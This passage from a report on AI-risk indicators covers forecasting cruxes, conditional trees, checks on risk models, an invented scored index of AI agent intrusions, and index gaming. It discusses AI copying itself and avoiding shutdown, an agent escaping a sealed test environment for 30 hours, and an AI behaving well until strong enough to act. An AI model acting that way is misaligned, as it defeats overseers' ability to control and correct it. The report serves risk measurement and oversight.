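| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
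| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. An index should leave out such questions because it would be using opinions to measure opinions. A better question is what would change those people's minds.

The question about self-copying AI was the crux most likely to bring the two groups together. For a typical pair, the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30 points, because the worried person would become much more worried, while a "no" would narrow it to 19. The break-in of July 2026 does not settle the question, because a "yes" also requires a finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

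The median sceptic gave the mathematical result a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%, but both groups said it would hardly matter. The worried group's median estimate of the catastrophe was 20% with such a result and 24% without it. An index that weighted mathematical breakthroughs heavily would therefore jump after an event that neither group considered important. Asking the participants whether they still think so would be worthwhile, because people may be poor at predicting what will change their minds.

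Value of information also gives low scores to warning signs that are unlikely to occur, even when they would change a forecast greatly. The sceptics said that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they thought this so unlikely that the question scored almost zero. A publisher should list these warning signs separately, since alarms are meant to cover unlikely events.

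With eleven people in each group, most of the ranking is noise. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants, only a few of the top questions reliably stayed near the top. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that it did not ask how the cruxes are related. An index that adds up five cruxes with one common cause would count the same news five times.

### Conditional trees

People seldom think of good cruxes without help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way of finding them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that would raise this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later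 date, and then a third. The result is a chain of warning signs, each with a new estimate of the extinction risk.

The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions, and eight forecasters with strong records estimated how much the answer to each would change their view. The team then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular ones about AI from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

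The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Its answer would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty. The second-best question was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet, and its answer would remove 3.6%. For the best of the popular questions, the figure was 0.3%. The difference is large, but there were only eight forecasters, and most were sceptical about AI risk. The experts preferred somewhat different questions, especially ones about whether developers had succeeded in making AI safe.

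The method is slow, and the interviewers found that people tended to propose dramatic events instead of more likely but duller ones. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators on a public forecasting site, so anyone can now forecast them.

All these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. Dai and colleagues show how to check this afterwards. They asked eight language models for cruxes on 293 questions from a betting market and recorded the market's probability for a day before (p) and a day after (p′) each crux was settled. Each crux then scores

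p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)),

and the average over many cruxes is an estimate of their value of information. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, so picking cruxes that really move opinion is hard.

An index publisher could do the same with an expert panel, by asking for its estimate just before and just after a component changes. The publisher should drop a component that repeatedly fails to change the estimate. But a component can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. Choosing components this way makes an index follow informed opinion, so the publisher still needs the record of outcomes to check whether that opinion was right.

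### Substitutes for an outcome record

The top rungs of the ladder have no outcomes to check an indicator against. Jackson and colleagues discussed this problem at a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modelling. They point out that a flood risk model can be compared with flood records, whereas the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model is valid without testing it against outcomes, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. The participants did not resolve this problem, but they suggested several partial checks.

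| Check | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis: change one input and see how far the result moves | Errors in that input matter little | Whether the model leaves out a route to catastrophe |
| Stability of rankings: see whether the same inputs stay most important when different experts supply the numbers | The model is consistent | Whether the ranking is true, since a wrong model can be just as stable |
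| Partial validation: test one link, for example in a randomised trial | That link is about right | Whether the other links are right, or how they combine |
| Several models side by side | The result does not depend on one modeller's assumptions | Whether all the modellers made the same mistake |

Partial validation seems the most valuable of these checks because only it brings in new facts about the world. For example, AI gave no large advantage to the 153 novices in the laboratory trial. That result contradicted most forecasters' predictions and could have contradicted a risk model. The other three checks compare a model with itself or with other models, so they can expose a bad model but give only limited support to a good one.

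The case for several models is stronger for choosing between precautions. Two models' estimates of the expected damage may differ tenfold, yet both may show that one precaution prevents more of it than another. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. That is right for a government dividing a fixed budget, but the agreement does not help it decide how large the budget should be, because the rule p > C/L depends on the level of the risk.

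Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. For AI, this is possible only on the lower rungs, where there are results to check predictions against.

The workshop also produced a reason to keep an index small. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. Most current models treat inputs as uncorrelated, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

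Participants added that many models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their results are better read as lower bounds. Acting is therefore justified if the lower bound is above C/L, but a lower bound below C/L does not show that doing nothing is safe.

Finally, they proposed a register of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. A new attack method or a much more capable model would prompt a review of the assumptions it affects before the next scheduled one. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for forecasts of AGI, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. If the 2025 forecasters of epidemic risk had kept such a register, OpenAI's o3 would have triggered a review within months, because it passed a test that they had not expected AI to pass until after 2030.

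### An invented index, scored over two years

The numbers here are invented. An institute starts an index in January 2027. At the start of each quarter, it publishes the probability of each of two events in that quarter. An *entry* is a case where an AI agent gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. A *stay* is an entry that lasts more than a day. Two judges who do not see the index decide what happened.

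| Quarter | Probability of an entry | Entry? | Probability of a stay | Stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 40% | yes | 10% | no |
| Spring 2027 | 40% | no | 10% | no |
| Summer 2027 | 50% | yes | 10% | no |
| Late 2027 | 50% | yes | 20% | yes |
| Early 2028 | 60% | yes | 30% | no |
| Spring 2028 | 60% | yes | 40% | no |
| Summer 2028 | 70% | yes | 40% | yes |
| Late 2028 | 70% | yes | 20% | no |

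The institute had named the 2026 rate as its baseline in advance. Entries had occurred in three of that year's four quarters and stays in one, so the baseline probabilities are always 75% for an entry and 25% for a stay.

| | Entries | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with an event, as the index expected | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Quarters with an event, as the judges found | 7 | 2 |
| Brier score of the index | 0.190 | 0.165 |
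| Brier score of the baseline | 0.125 | 0.188 |

The index failed on entries. Its probabilities were too low throughout, despite a steady rise that looked impressive, and it scored worse than a rule that needs no staff. If its probabilities had been right, there would have been only about a 6% chance of seven or more quarters with an entry.

The index beat the baseline by 12% on stays, but this means little with only eight forecasts. If the stay in summer 2028 had not happened, the index would have scored 0.140 and the baseline 0.125.

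The readings can also be scored in money. Suppose an insurer loses $4 million whenever a stay occurs, unless it has paid $1 million for extra monitoring that quarter. Its cut-off is therefore 25%. If it had followed the index, it would have paid for monitoring in the first three quarters of 2028, caught one stay and missed the one in late 2027, at a total cost of $7 million. Always paying or never paying would each have cost $8 million, so the index would have saved the insurer $1 million despite two false alarms and a miss.

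One of those false alarms was the 40% warning. According to the log, a developer read it in spring 2028 and cut its test environment off from the internet. Outside testers later ran the same agent in a sealed copy of the old environment, and it got out and stayed out for 30 hours. Under a rule written in 2026, the judges list this as a prevented stay. Counting it as a correct warning raises the precision of the warnings from one third to two thirds. The Brier scores become 0.190 for the index and 0.250 for the baseline, so the index's lead doubles to 24%. The institute should publish the results both with and without this case, because the test showed that the agent could get out but didn't establish that it would have.

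The index also gave a 2% yearly probability of an AI event that kills 50 people. No such event happened in two years, but that rules out only yearly probabilities above 78%, so this part of the index remains untested.

From 2029 the institute asks how many entries there will be in a quarter instead of whether there will be any, because entries now happen in nearly every quarter and a yes-or-no question can't show a further rise. It doesn't change the formula for stays, because adjusting it to match only two events would mostly be fitting it to chance. But it does add data from contractors, because the judges found that the stay the index missed began at a contractor whose systems it didn't cover. The institute also publishes the old version alongside the new one for a year, so that readers can tell whether a jump in January 2029 came from a rise in danger or from the new data.

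### Gaming

An obvious worry is that people will aim for a good score instead of a true reading. For the forecasters themselves, the Brier score is a fairly good defence. Somebody who believes p but states s can expect a score of

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The first part does not depend on what they state, and the second is lowest when s = p, so forecasters get the best expected score by being honest. But a prize for first place tempts them to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast wins more often than a sensible one even though its average score is worse. A publisher can also improve its average by asking easy questions, such as whether the world will end next week. Someone else should therefore choose the questions. Failing that, the publisher should fix them before the year begins and score itself only against a baseline on the same questions.

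Companies are harder to deal with because they can improve an indicator's reading without reducing the danger, as Google once did by accident with a model's written reasoning. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations independent of the companies run tests that developers cannot see in advance, with new questions as often as every month. An index publisher could publish its formula but keep the test questions secret. Companies can also hide incidents, so the publisher should keep a separate count of events that outsiders discover.

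Companies could still game an index built this way, but they have the same reasons to game one that nobody scores. Scoring at least gives outsiders a chance to notice when readings fall without a drop in incidents.

### Precursors that do not resemble the catastrophe

The more serious objection is that a good record on small events may not be evidence of accuracy on a large one. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk, and conflict forecasters who do well on continuing wars mostly miss new ones. In the invented index, skill did not carry over even between the neighbouring rungs of entries and stays.

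Unlike a flood or a reactor, an AI system might recognise when it was too weak to succeed and behave well until it was strong enough. Precursors would then become rarer as the danger grew, and a ladder of incidents would wrongly show the risk falling. Nobody has shown that any AI system does this over a long period, but the models in Huang and colleagues' tests were already good at recognising their situation.

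The opposite error is also possible, because a precursor can happen in a harmless way. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that their sceptics may have expected this. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a case that only technically meets the criteria. Judges should therefore record whether each case met the definition and which safeguards failed.

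A publisher can reduce the problem by including rungs from several routes to catastrophe, and by staging the later steps under controlled conditions instead of only counting the early ones. It can also test the ladder. If entries become more common for several years but stays do not, entries are a poor guide to stays and should be given less weight. There will still be a gap between the highest rung ever reached and catastrophe. The publisher can show its reasoning about that gap and its forecasting record on the lower rungs, but it should give the probability of crossing the gap separately and label it as untested.
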